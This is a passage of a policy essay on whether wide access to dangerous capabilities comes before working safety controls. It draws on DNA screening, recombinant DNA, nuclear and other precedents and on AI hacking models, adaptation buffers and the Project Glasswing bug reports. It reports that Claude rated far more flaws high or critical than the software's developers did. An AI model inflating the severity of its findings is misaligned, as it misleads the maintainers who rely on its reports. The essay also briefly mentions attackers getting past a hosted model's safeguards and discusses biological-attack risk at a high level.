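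The answer changes if the capability is making a dangerous virus. Turning a piece of DNA into a virus takes skill and equipment that most people do not have. By this standard, mass access has not arrived, and screening might still mature first.

Sentinel Bio defines success more modestly. By 2030, it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, an attacker could turn to the remaining suppliers, so Sentinel also wants to keep secret which companies might let a dangerous order through. That may conflict with the US policy. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Honest researchers need this list, but it could also lead attackers to the companies that aren't on it.

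### Why has no one used ordered DNA in a mass-casualty attack?

Epstein and colleagues describe three views of DNA synthesis screening. People who think the risk is low argue that screening is largely for show, because universities and funders already keep research safe. Others think screening is useful mainly because it protects the industry from liability. A third group thinks AI will let a malicious person design a pandemic virus, so every company needs sophisticated screening. The absence of attacks seems to favour the low-risk view, but how strongly depends on why there have been none.

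An attacker has to try, get the DNA and turn it into a weapon. The number of attacks we should expect is therefore roughly:

expected attacks = attempts × chance of getting the DNA × chance of making a weapon from it

The second factor was probably not small enough to explain more than 20 years without an attack. Many companies did not screen in 2006, and most of those in the MIT test supplied the DNA. Screening could still have prevented some attacks. The MIT researchers were experts, and an amateur would be more likely to make a mistake that a company noticed. Screening may also discourage people from ordering at all.

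The difficulty of the laboratory work is a better explanation for people without training. Ordering DNA is the first of many steps, and each later step can fail. Much of what a biologist knows comes from practice and does not appear in published instructions. Sceptics made this point in the 2010s, when others warned that cheap DNA and online sequences would make biological weapons easy to build.

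In 2018 David Evans and colleagues in Canada published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists had thought too hard to make. Many molecular biologists could have done the work, so difficulty doesn't explain why trained people haven't used synthetic DNA to cause a catastrophe. The most likely reason is that very few wanted to. Those who did also had other options. The anthrax letters of 2001, for example, contained bacteria that somebody had grown without synthetic DNA.

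The absence of attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. If attacks happened at random, once every eight years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the 24 years since the first synthetic virus. The record makes frequent attacks unlikely, but it can't rule out a rate of one every 20 or 30 years, which would be alarming if a single attack could start a pandemic.

The record also can't show whether screening helps. Suppose there had been 20 attempts and only 1% of people who got the DNA could make a weapon from it. Without screening, the chance of seeing no attacks would be about 82%. If screening stopped 90% of attempts, the chance would be about 98%. We would probably see no attacks in either case, so their absence is only weak evidence that screening works.

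AI could change this by making the laboratory work easier. Epstein and colleagues think language models could substantially lower the expertise needed to misuse genetic material. If AI raised the chance of making a weapon from 1% to 20% in the same example, 20 attempts would lead to an average of four attacks without screening and 0.4 with it. Each successful check would prevent 20 times as much harm, and the companies that still didn't screen would be much more dangerous.

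## In what order did access and safety arrive for other technologies?

Safety came before wide access for recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons, while access came first for steam boilers, cars and consumer drones. Biologists paused some of their work on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on precautions, but the accidents they feared never happened, and their rules did not address biological weapons. Ordinary people have not obtained nuclear weapons, mainly because the material for them is hard to make. Boilers and cars became much safer only after many people had died, and no safeguard yet reliably stops people from misusing drones.

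The table uses the same kinds of dates as the AI comparison, except that a physical technology needs only one access date. Access by ordinary businesses counts as well as access by individuals.

| Technology | *T*<sub>first</sub> | *T*<sub>access</sub> | *T*<sub>control</sub> | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | By 1995 | 1976, for accidents only | Up to +19 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Not yet | Scarce material from the start, treaty from 1970 | Positive so far |
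| Steam boilers | About 1800, for high pressure | By the 1830s | 1914 onwards, for US factories | About −80 years |
| Cars | 1886 | From 1908 | From 1966, for US safety standards | About −58 years |
| Consumer drones | About 2010 | 2013 | Not yet | Negative and growing |

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning work that could have put DNA from SV40, a virus suspected of causing cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned that this might endanger laboratory workers, and Berg held off. By the summer of 1973, however, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'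 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The method soon began to spread. Time's *Doomsday* reports that scientists were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, and that some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking everyone to stop two types of experiment, which *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes as giving bacteria new kinds of drug resistance and joining animal virus genes to plasmids. Many scientists protested, but they all observed the pause.

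In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions would start strict and change as scientists learned more. Some experiments would have to wait, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

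The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment. The lowest was ordinary good practice, and the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria. At the middle of three levels of biological containment, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

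*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that two decades after the 1975 Asilomar conference, good high schools were teaching recombinant DNA techniques and most experiments were unregulated. Safety therefore came before mass access. The materials were cheap and the method was already spreading, so this order was due to human caution.

Unusual conditions supported that caution. Few people could do the experiments, most of them knew one another, and the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research, so a scientist who broke the rules could lose funding. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients without permission in 1980, his existing grants suffered and he had difficulty getting new ones for three years. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that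 companies that took no NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Waiting also meant giving up relatively little. Useful products took longer to develop than scientists had predicted and began to appear in large numbers only in the mid-1980s, so nobody had to withdraw a profitable product in 1974. In the foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the whole process delayed research by two or three years at most. AI developers, by contrast, would lose sales from the first day of a pause.

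### Did the early controls match the real hazard?

The guidelines were stricter than the risk of accidents required. Berg and Singer report that scientists had done millions of experiments in 20 years without any documented harm to public health. The strict rules explain little of that record, because the NIH relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s and accidents still didn't happen. The critics who had said in 1975 that the experiments were harmless seem to have been right.

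Nobody could have known this in advance, and Fredrickson writes that the rules severely limited experiments, which hampered efforts to measure the actual danger. Walters thinks the initial strictness was reasonable and that the larger mistake was to publish the 1976 guidelines without a clear procedure for revising them. As a result, proposals to loosen a rule could look like attempts to break it. A developer that adopts cautious AI safeguards could face the same problem if it doesn't decide beforehand what evidence would justify relaxing them.

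The guidelines also missed a real hazard. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the meeting that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the conference was not designed to deal with the question. A working group had wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against building altered microbes for military use. The organisers left this out, partly because some participants saw the issue as one of freedom to do research.

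The Soviet Union had already started a programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA, and Cobb says it succeeded. Laboratory containment could not have stopped a government from making weapons on purpose, and the NIH had no grants to withdraw from Soviet military scientists. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union was a member, but the treaty provided no way to verify compliance. Imperiale and Casadevall note that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent in the 50 years since Asilomar. This record is reassuring about the use of biological weapons, but it doesn't show whether states have developed them.

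So the positive margin in the table applies only to accidents by well-meaning researchers. A government had the capability for deliberate misuse before any effective control existed, and DNA synthesis later gave ordinary buyers a new route to it. Asilomar is therefore a poor precedent for keeping a capability away from people who want to cause harm, though it is a good one for research laboratories that want to avoid accidents.

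### Nuclear weapons and materials

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Montilla recalls that in 1960 John F. Kennedy feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Knox and Squassoni (2021) describe a 1963 Defense Department memo that predicted a total of 12. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and no private person or group is known to have built one.

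Nuclear weapons are hard to build because of the material they need, not because their design is secret. In the 1960s a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design. Building it would have required highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industrial plant to produce. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call enriched uranium a physical bottleneck that is "genuinely hard to get around". Even with this bottleneck, they add, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

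Experts disagree about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty, signed in 1968 and in force from 1970, commits members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. According to Knox and Squassoni, most observers think it was pivotal. The sceptics in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reply that countries joined because they already didn't want the weapons, so membership reflected their intentions but didn't change them. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the early treaty as weak because it lacked effective verification, and because France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out.

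The treaty can't explain why only five countries had tested a weapon before it existed. Cost and a lack of military need, both listed in the 1963 memo, probably held other countries back. Political pressure had a clearer effect later. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* says that military or diplomatic coercion halted the programmes of Iraq, Libya and Syria, and that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory. All these efforts were aimed at governments. The scarcity of nuclear material was probably enough to prevent mass access.

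Even scarce material sometimes goes missing. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Only 359 (about 8%) were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Most of the material could not have made a nuclear bomb. Of the 290 cases of probable trafficking or malicious use counted up to 2019, only 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*.

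These figures can't show whether control of nuclear material improved, because the IAEA has no comparable record from before 1993 and counts only what governments report. They do show that controls can work even if some material gets out, provided that a thief needs a large quantity. A bomb takes kilograms of material, so someone who steals a few grams has to keep stealing, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights needs to succeed only once.

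### Steam boilers

High-pressure steam engines came into use around 1800. By 1838 the United States had about 3,000 steam engines in boats, locomotives and factories, and their owners generally didn't need permission to run them. After a series of steamboat explosions, Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a stronger one with federal inspectors in 1852. The 1852 law covered passenger boats but not factories.

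Insurers did much of the early safety work on boilers used on land. By the 1860s, companies in Britain and the United States were inspecting the boilers they insured. An explosion cost the insurer money, so it had good reason to find a corroded plate before it failed. Owners had reason to cooperate because an explosion could destroy their factories.

Insurance did not prevent every disaster. In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. After another explosion in 1906, engineers drafted a short set of rules, including limits on pressure, and the state legislature endorsed them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first full boiler code in 1914, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules.

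Boilers are clearly much safer now, although there is no clean comparison of deaths before and after the code. The insurer ICW Group's *Boiler Safety Stats and Facts* lists 23,338 accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels. Boilers killed 63 people in those accidents, only five more than died in Brockton in one morning. Human failings such as poor maintenance or letting the water run low caused 83% of the accidents, which suggests that the equipment is now fairly sound.

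Inspection probably helped. The National Board, which represents American boiler inspectors, argues that inspections prevent accidents, on the grounds that inspectors find far more violations than there are accidents. This is reasonable but weak evidence, since many of those violations might never have caused an explosion.

### Cars

Karl Benz patented a car in 1886, but few people could afford one until Henry Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. It cost $850 at first and less than $300 by the mid-1920s. As with AI models, a high price only delayed wide access.

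Congress did not authorise national safety standards for cars until 1966. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) points out that government agencies could set industry-wide standards, which a single manufacturer would have struggled to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites seat belts as a safety measure that supported both innovation and public trust.

US road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2019. The new standards don't account for all of this decline, because the rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 as roads, traffic rules and drivers improved. If we count those early improvements as a working control, the margin in the table shrinks by several decades but stays negative, since millions of Americans already had cars by 1921.

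Even after engineers invent a safety device, old cars remain on the road without it. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012) calculates that, at 10 million sales a year, a device fitted to every new car from the day of its invention would take at least 24 years to reach the whole US fleet of 240 million vehicles. In practice it takes longer, because new devices usually start as expensive options. Front airbags returned to the market in 1984, and the article projected that 95% of vehicles would have them by 2016.

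Anti-lock brakes spread just as fast without any legal requirement, but researchers had not shown that they saved many lives. A safety measure can therefore be in use almost everywhere and still not do what people hoped.

Exhaust pollution took longer to recognise than crashes. Anyone could see a crash, but the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out only in the 1950s that car exhaust was producing the smog over Los Angeles. By then cars were widespread, and an industry depended on them.

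### Consumer drones

Small camera drones became easy to buy and fly in the early 2010s. The Chinese company DJI released its first Phantom in January 2013, for less than $1,000. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not require owners to register until December 2015, and a court suspended that rule for hobbyists during much of 2017. By 2017, Islamic State fighters in Iraq were dropping small bombs from consumer drones. In December 2018, reports of drones at Gatwick Airport near London disrupted about 1,000 flights, and the police never found out who was responsible.

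Since March 2024 the FAA has enforced a rule that most drones must broadcast their identity and location. This helps the authorities find a careless owner, but a determined attacker can use a drone that does not broadcast. There is no good measure of harm before and after the rule. Reports of drones near airports are unreliable because pilots can mistake birds or balloons for drones.

Drone manufacturers' voluntary safeguards resemble those of AI developers in that users can remove them and the company can withdraw them. DJI's software stopped its drones from taking off near airports, and other people soon sold tools to remove the restriction. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings, leaving the decision to the pilot.

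### What set the order?

*Social Control of Technological Risks* says that to control a dangerous technology, a society must understand the danger and have the power to act. The historian David Collingridge argued that societies seldom have both at once. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard.

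Scientists understood the dangers of recombinant DNA poorly, but they were a small group with one main source of money, so they could act anyway. Civil nuclear reactors have a similar advantage because they are few and large, trained staff run them, and almost everyone agrees that they need strict controls. Engineers can therefore add several layers of protection without knowing exactly which failure to expect. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the result as a success despite Chernobyl, which killed about 35 people soon after the accident and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. By comparison, pollution from US coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

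Millions of people owned cars and drones before regulators acted. Regulators then had to influence every owner or work through the manufacturers. Closed AI models are more like reactors, because a few companies run them and can add protections centrally. An open-weight model is more like a drone once people have downloaded it, except that its developer can't stop others from making more copies.

Whether insurance encourages safeguards also depends on who gets hurt. A boiler owner had a great deal to lose from an explosion, and an insurer could easily inspect a boiler because it stayed in one place. A drone pilot is in no danger if the drone hits an aircraft, and may be hard to identify afterwards. AI misuse also mostly harms third parties, so insurance is less likely to encourage safeguards against it than it was to make boilers safer.

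Visible accidents speed up control, but only after access has arrived. The Massachusetts explosions led to boiler rules within about two years because everyone could see what had failed. Smog took much longer to control, and the Soviet weapons programme stayed secret. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that controlling a danger tends to be slower and more contentious when scientists have only just discovered how it causes harm. It also lists AI among technologies that are hard to regulate because one name covers many different activities.

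### How far can history guide us?

We can't estimate how often safety comes first from these five cases, because they were chosen to include both outcomes. Access came first in three and safety in two, but another writer could pick five different technologies and get any split, so the count is not evidence about the odds for AI.

No systematic study seems to have compared the dates of wide access and working controls across many technologies. The closest source is *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, whose author complains that few researchers have compiled such data and offers rough estimates. Computer hacking went about 30 years before serious laws and enforcement, high-frequency trading had gone more than five, and self-driving cars more than six. The last two figures are minimums because those lags had not ended when the author wrote. All three measure the time until governments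 responded, and working controls may come much later.

Most of the research looks at one precedent at a time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to think about AI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced Katja Grace's investigation into whether the Asilomar conference deserves its reputation as a success. Such studies can explain why a control worked, but they can't show how often safety comes before access.

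Earlier safety controls also had time to improve through accidents. Engineers learned from thousands of boiler explosions, each of which did limited damage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that letting controls fall behind and then catch up counts as success only if the harm is neither sudden nor irreversible. People might not get a second chance to improve their safeguards after an AI-assisted pandemic, though they probably would after ordinary hacking.

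AI is also moving faster. Biologists took two years to go from the July 1974 letter to the NIH guidelines, which people regard as quick. About five months after Mythos Preview, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building exploits. At that pace, open-weight developers could catch up with the leaders almost five times during a process as long as Asilomar's.

The largest difference is that software costs almost nothing to copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex facilities, with model weights, which spread cheaply after release. Inspectors can count uranium, and a car maker can recall a faulty model, but neither method works on a file that anyone can duplicate in private. This weakens proposals to treat AI like nuclear material, at least once the weights are public.

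Older software may therefore be a better guide than any of the five cases. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government, fearing that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages, imposed export controls on encryption programs and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released one. Courts and later governments lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have also been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them. In both cases people had access before anyone could prevent misuse, and wide access improved security overall. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet went through a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they do not expect the change to AI to be smooth either.

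## If access comes first, is there time to prepare?

There is some time to prepare, but probably not enough for most defenders. If downloadable models match the best closed ones after four to seven months, organisations that install updates promptly can fix most flaws that have a patch in that time, while slower organisations stay exposed. Many flaws have no patch. By November 2026, open-source developers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Defences against biological attacks take even longer to build. Governments could delay access, but a US law can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing model weights.

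### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still build defences. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, measures it up to the date when the capability becomes widely available:

adaptation buffer = *T*<sub>access</sub> − *T*<sub>warning</sub>

Here *T*<sub>warning</sub> is the date when people can clearly see the capability coming. The buffer doesn't depend on anyone learning to control the model. Even if no control is ready when the public gets the capability, the harm may be small if society has used the buffer to prepare.

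The buffer ends because any given capability gets cheaper to build. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the best models of the day from policies aimed at a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Governments can track the few organisations that can afford to build the best models, but falling training costs let more and more organisations match any particular model. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

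The buffer can begin before any model has the capability. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Toner considered that warning clear enough to start preparing.

Defenders would have more time to prepare if they got earlier warning from better forecasts and tests, or if developers delayed wide access, for example by keeping new models private for a while. An extra month of warning gives defenders as much time as an extra month of delay, without depriving anyone of a useful model. But people may ignore a forecast until they see a working demonstration.

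Defenders also can't be sure when the buffer will end. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Z.ai rapidly improved GLM-5.3 through further training, which shows how quickly this could happen. Hosted access can also end the buffer early. For attackers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, the buffer for network attacks at Mythos Preview's level lasted only 16 days.

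### What can society do with the time?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and further damage follows. Safeguards and release decisions act on the first two steps. Adaptation means accepting that the first two will happen and acting on the other three.

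Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. Bernardi and colleagues use the term remedy for reducing the damage from a successful theft, which the company can do, for example, by keeping false documents on its servers to mislead the thief.

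The same categories apply to larger attacks. The hacking examples below come from Bernardi and colleagues, and the biological ones from Toner's list of possible defences:

| Type of adaptation | Attack on a power grid | Release of a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | AI tools that help protect the grid | A broad flu vaccine, given in advance |
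| Remedy | Spare equipment and rapid repair plans | Stockpiled masks and fast vaccine production |

These measures help whether the attacker downloaded a model, stole it or got past a hosted model's filters. They also let people keep using AI for legitimate work, whereas removing a model's knowledge of virology, for example, could hinder students and scientists who study disease as well as a terrorist.

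Adaptation usually takes planning and money. Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian deaths in the UK fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people became more careful. They also compare AI with climate change, where governments and companies try to cut emissions and prepare for the warming that will happen anyway. About 27% of climate finance goes to such preparation. Bernardi and colleagues think efforts to deal with advanced AI have focused too heavily on the models themselves.

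### Could governments stop the spread instead?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states, as they do with nuclear material. They propose three kinds of control:

- **Chips.** Sellers would need licences for advanced AI chips, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyers said they were. Chips could also report their location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad.
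- **Weights.** Developers would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. Countries would agree not to publish models above certain levels, such as one as capable as an expert virologist.
- **Use.** Hosts would block dangerous requests and check the identity of customers who need restricted abilities. Governments would test the safeguards.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect to keep model weights safe from a rival superpower. They say that would take years and could drive away many of the foreign researchers US companies depend on. But they think the United States and China could agree to keep dangerous models from terrorists, because terrorists who had them would threaten both countries. The two countries have cooperated on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for similar reasons.

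Toner accepts that these measures can provide time to prepare, but doesn't accept that they can work indefinitely. As costs fall, governments would have to monitor more people. Chip controls can limit who builds a large computing cluster, but they can't stop somebody from running a downloaded model on eight chips in a basement.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also object to relying on a single point of control. If governments depend on keeping AI scarce, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat that policy, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. This objection is only partly fair to Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose several layers of protection. But all those layers control chips or models, so they offer little help once a dangerous open-weight model is public.

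The case for delaying access is strongest in biology, where a single successful attack could kill millions and defences take years to build. An agreement not to publish expert-level virology models could be worth having even if it lasted only two years. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a temporary delay like this. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to want a lasting one, and nobody has explained how it would survive once hundreds of organisations could afford to train such a model.

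### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of how well defenders use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners so they could repair critical software before attackers had a similar model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's search of open-source software found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

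Little is known about how many of these flaws the partners fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public records don't include repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. One exception is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

The open-source results are easier to check. Openwall (2026) quotes the totals that Anthropic published in May for flaws reported and patched, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

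| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The speed of fixes is limited by the people who have to confirm that each flaw is real, write a report, and design and test a patch. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws. The developers who maintain open-source software are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

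Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they don't have to wait for an outside volunteer to accept a report. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7.

#### Are the reports useful?

Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is sceptical about Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws. It says Anthropic added just 15 between September and November, while finding almost 12,000 more possible flaws.

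That count is too low because it comes from a public ledger that shows fewer fixes than Anthropic's main total, which includes every flaw that a developer has patched after receiving a report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave that total as 421 in September. It had reached 629 by November, so developers had patched about 200 more flaws in roughly two months. Patching is still much slower than discovery.

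Garrity has better evidence that Claude exaggerates the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's own developers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the developers called 51.3% high or critical. And of 442 published flaws that Garrity credits to Anthropic, attackers have exploited only two. Most of them may have been of little use to attackers, or the fixes may have come in time. As Cornelißen notes, VulnCheck has a reason to be critical because it sells data about software flaws. But the security expert Bruce Schneier was also suspicious of the low number of patches, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details.

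#### The strain on developers

By autumn, the flood of bug reports was changing how open-source projects worked. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, describes a service through which Anthropic sends reports that no person has reviewed to projects that ask for them. Cornelißen puts the number of these reports at nearly 5,000. Skipping that review removes one bottleneck, but the projects' developers still have to check whether each flaw is real.

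The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have had mixed results. In May, Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed. Only one was a security flaw, and it was minor. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. That saves its developers work, but attackers can read the reports. CIS's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs have forced some programmes for reporting flaws to close.

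Rushing the repairs creates other risks. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that patches written by AI can introduce new flaws, so people still need to review them.

Checking reports before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen's project uses AI to find flaws and verifies each one before reporting it, and developers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The project is far smaller than Glasswing, and Cornelißen is describing his own work, but the result suggests that developers respond well to reports they can trust.

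### How many systems would still be exposed?

A patch protects only the people who install it. CyberScoop reports Verizon's findings on more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025, they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied more than a billion repair records for the study, says in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

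These figures allow a rough estimate of how many systems remain vulnerable to a known flaw when an open-weight model catches up. The estimate uses two measured inputs:

- AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, or about 122 to 213 days.
- The median repair time is 43 days. The estimate applies this only to systems that eventually get the patch, because organisations fully fixed fewer than half of the flaws.

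The other inputs are assumptions:

- Defenders discover the flaw as soon as the closed model appears.
- Its developers release a patch either 14 days later, which was Anthropic's average for serious flaws, or 90 days later, which is the usual deadline before a finder publishes the details.
- Either every system eventually gets the patch or only 26% do. The 26% case is pessimistic, because an organisation that has repaired most of its machines still counts as not having fully fixed the flaw.
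- Among systems that will get the patch, the number still waiting halves every 43 days.

If *q* is the share of systems that ever get the patch and *t* is the number of days since its release, then

exposed share = (1 − *q*) + *q* × 2<sup>−*t*/43</sup>

Take GLM-5.3, whose weights may have come out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A patch released on day 14 would have been available for 129 days, or three times the median. If every system eventually got it, one in eight would still be exposed. For lags of four and seven months, the results are:

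| Patch released | Systems that ever get it | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 14 days | 100% | 18% | 4% |
| After 90 days | 100% | 60% | 14% |
| After 14 days | 26% | 79% | 75% |
| After 90 days | 26% | 90% | 78% |

Three extra months make a large difference if everyone eventually installs the patch, but little if most systems never get it. Both results apply only to flaws that have a patch. Most flaws Anthropic had reported by November had none, which left every affected system exposed.

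An organisation also has to fix many flaws at once, and an attacker needs only one that is still open. Verizon found that the median organisation had 11 flaws from the government list to fix in the earlier year, and according to CIS the number then rose by roughly half, to about 16. If each of the 16 had an independent one-in-eight chance of remaining open, the chance that at least one was open would be 88%. The chances aren't really independent, because an organisation that is slow to fix one flaw is probably slow to fix others.

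Publishing a patch can even help attackers, because it reveals the flaw it fixes, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed. Anthropic therefore also recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs. An attacker may not be able to break into a system even if it is exposed.

### Biology needs a longer head start

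Producing a new vaccine takes longer than GLM-5.3 took to catch up with Mythos Preview at building exploits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the UK approved the first vaccine to complete a large trial on 2 December, 326 days later. That was exceptionally fast and built on years of earlier research. Making and distributing enough doses took much longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

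Nobody can make a vaccine against a virus that an attacker hasn't chosen yet. During the buffer, governments can instead build factories that could switch quickly to a new vaccine, and fund drugs that work against many viruses. These projects usually take years.

Masks and other protective equipment are easier to prepare because they work against many diseases and factories already make them. It is harder to keep paying for a stockpile between outbreaks. The US government used much of its mask supply during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced it when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later.

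Systems to detect outbreaks can start fairly quickly but take time to cover a country. In September 2020, six months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the United States launched a national programme to test sewage for the coronavirus. Screening DNA orders has taken longest, about 21 years from the US advisory board's recommendation to full enforcement of the new federal policy.

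Researchers have no good estimate of the open-weight lag in biology, so they can't repeat the software calculation. If the lag is similar to the one in hacking, work on vaccines or screening that began only after the first dangerous model appeared would come too late, so governments would have to act on a forecast. A biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives governments an advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend making those harder to obtain now, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

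### What could make access wait?

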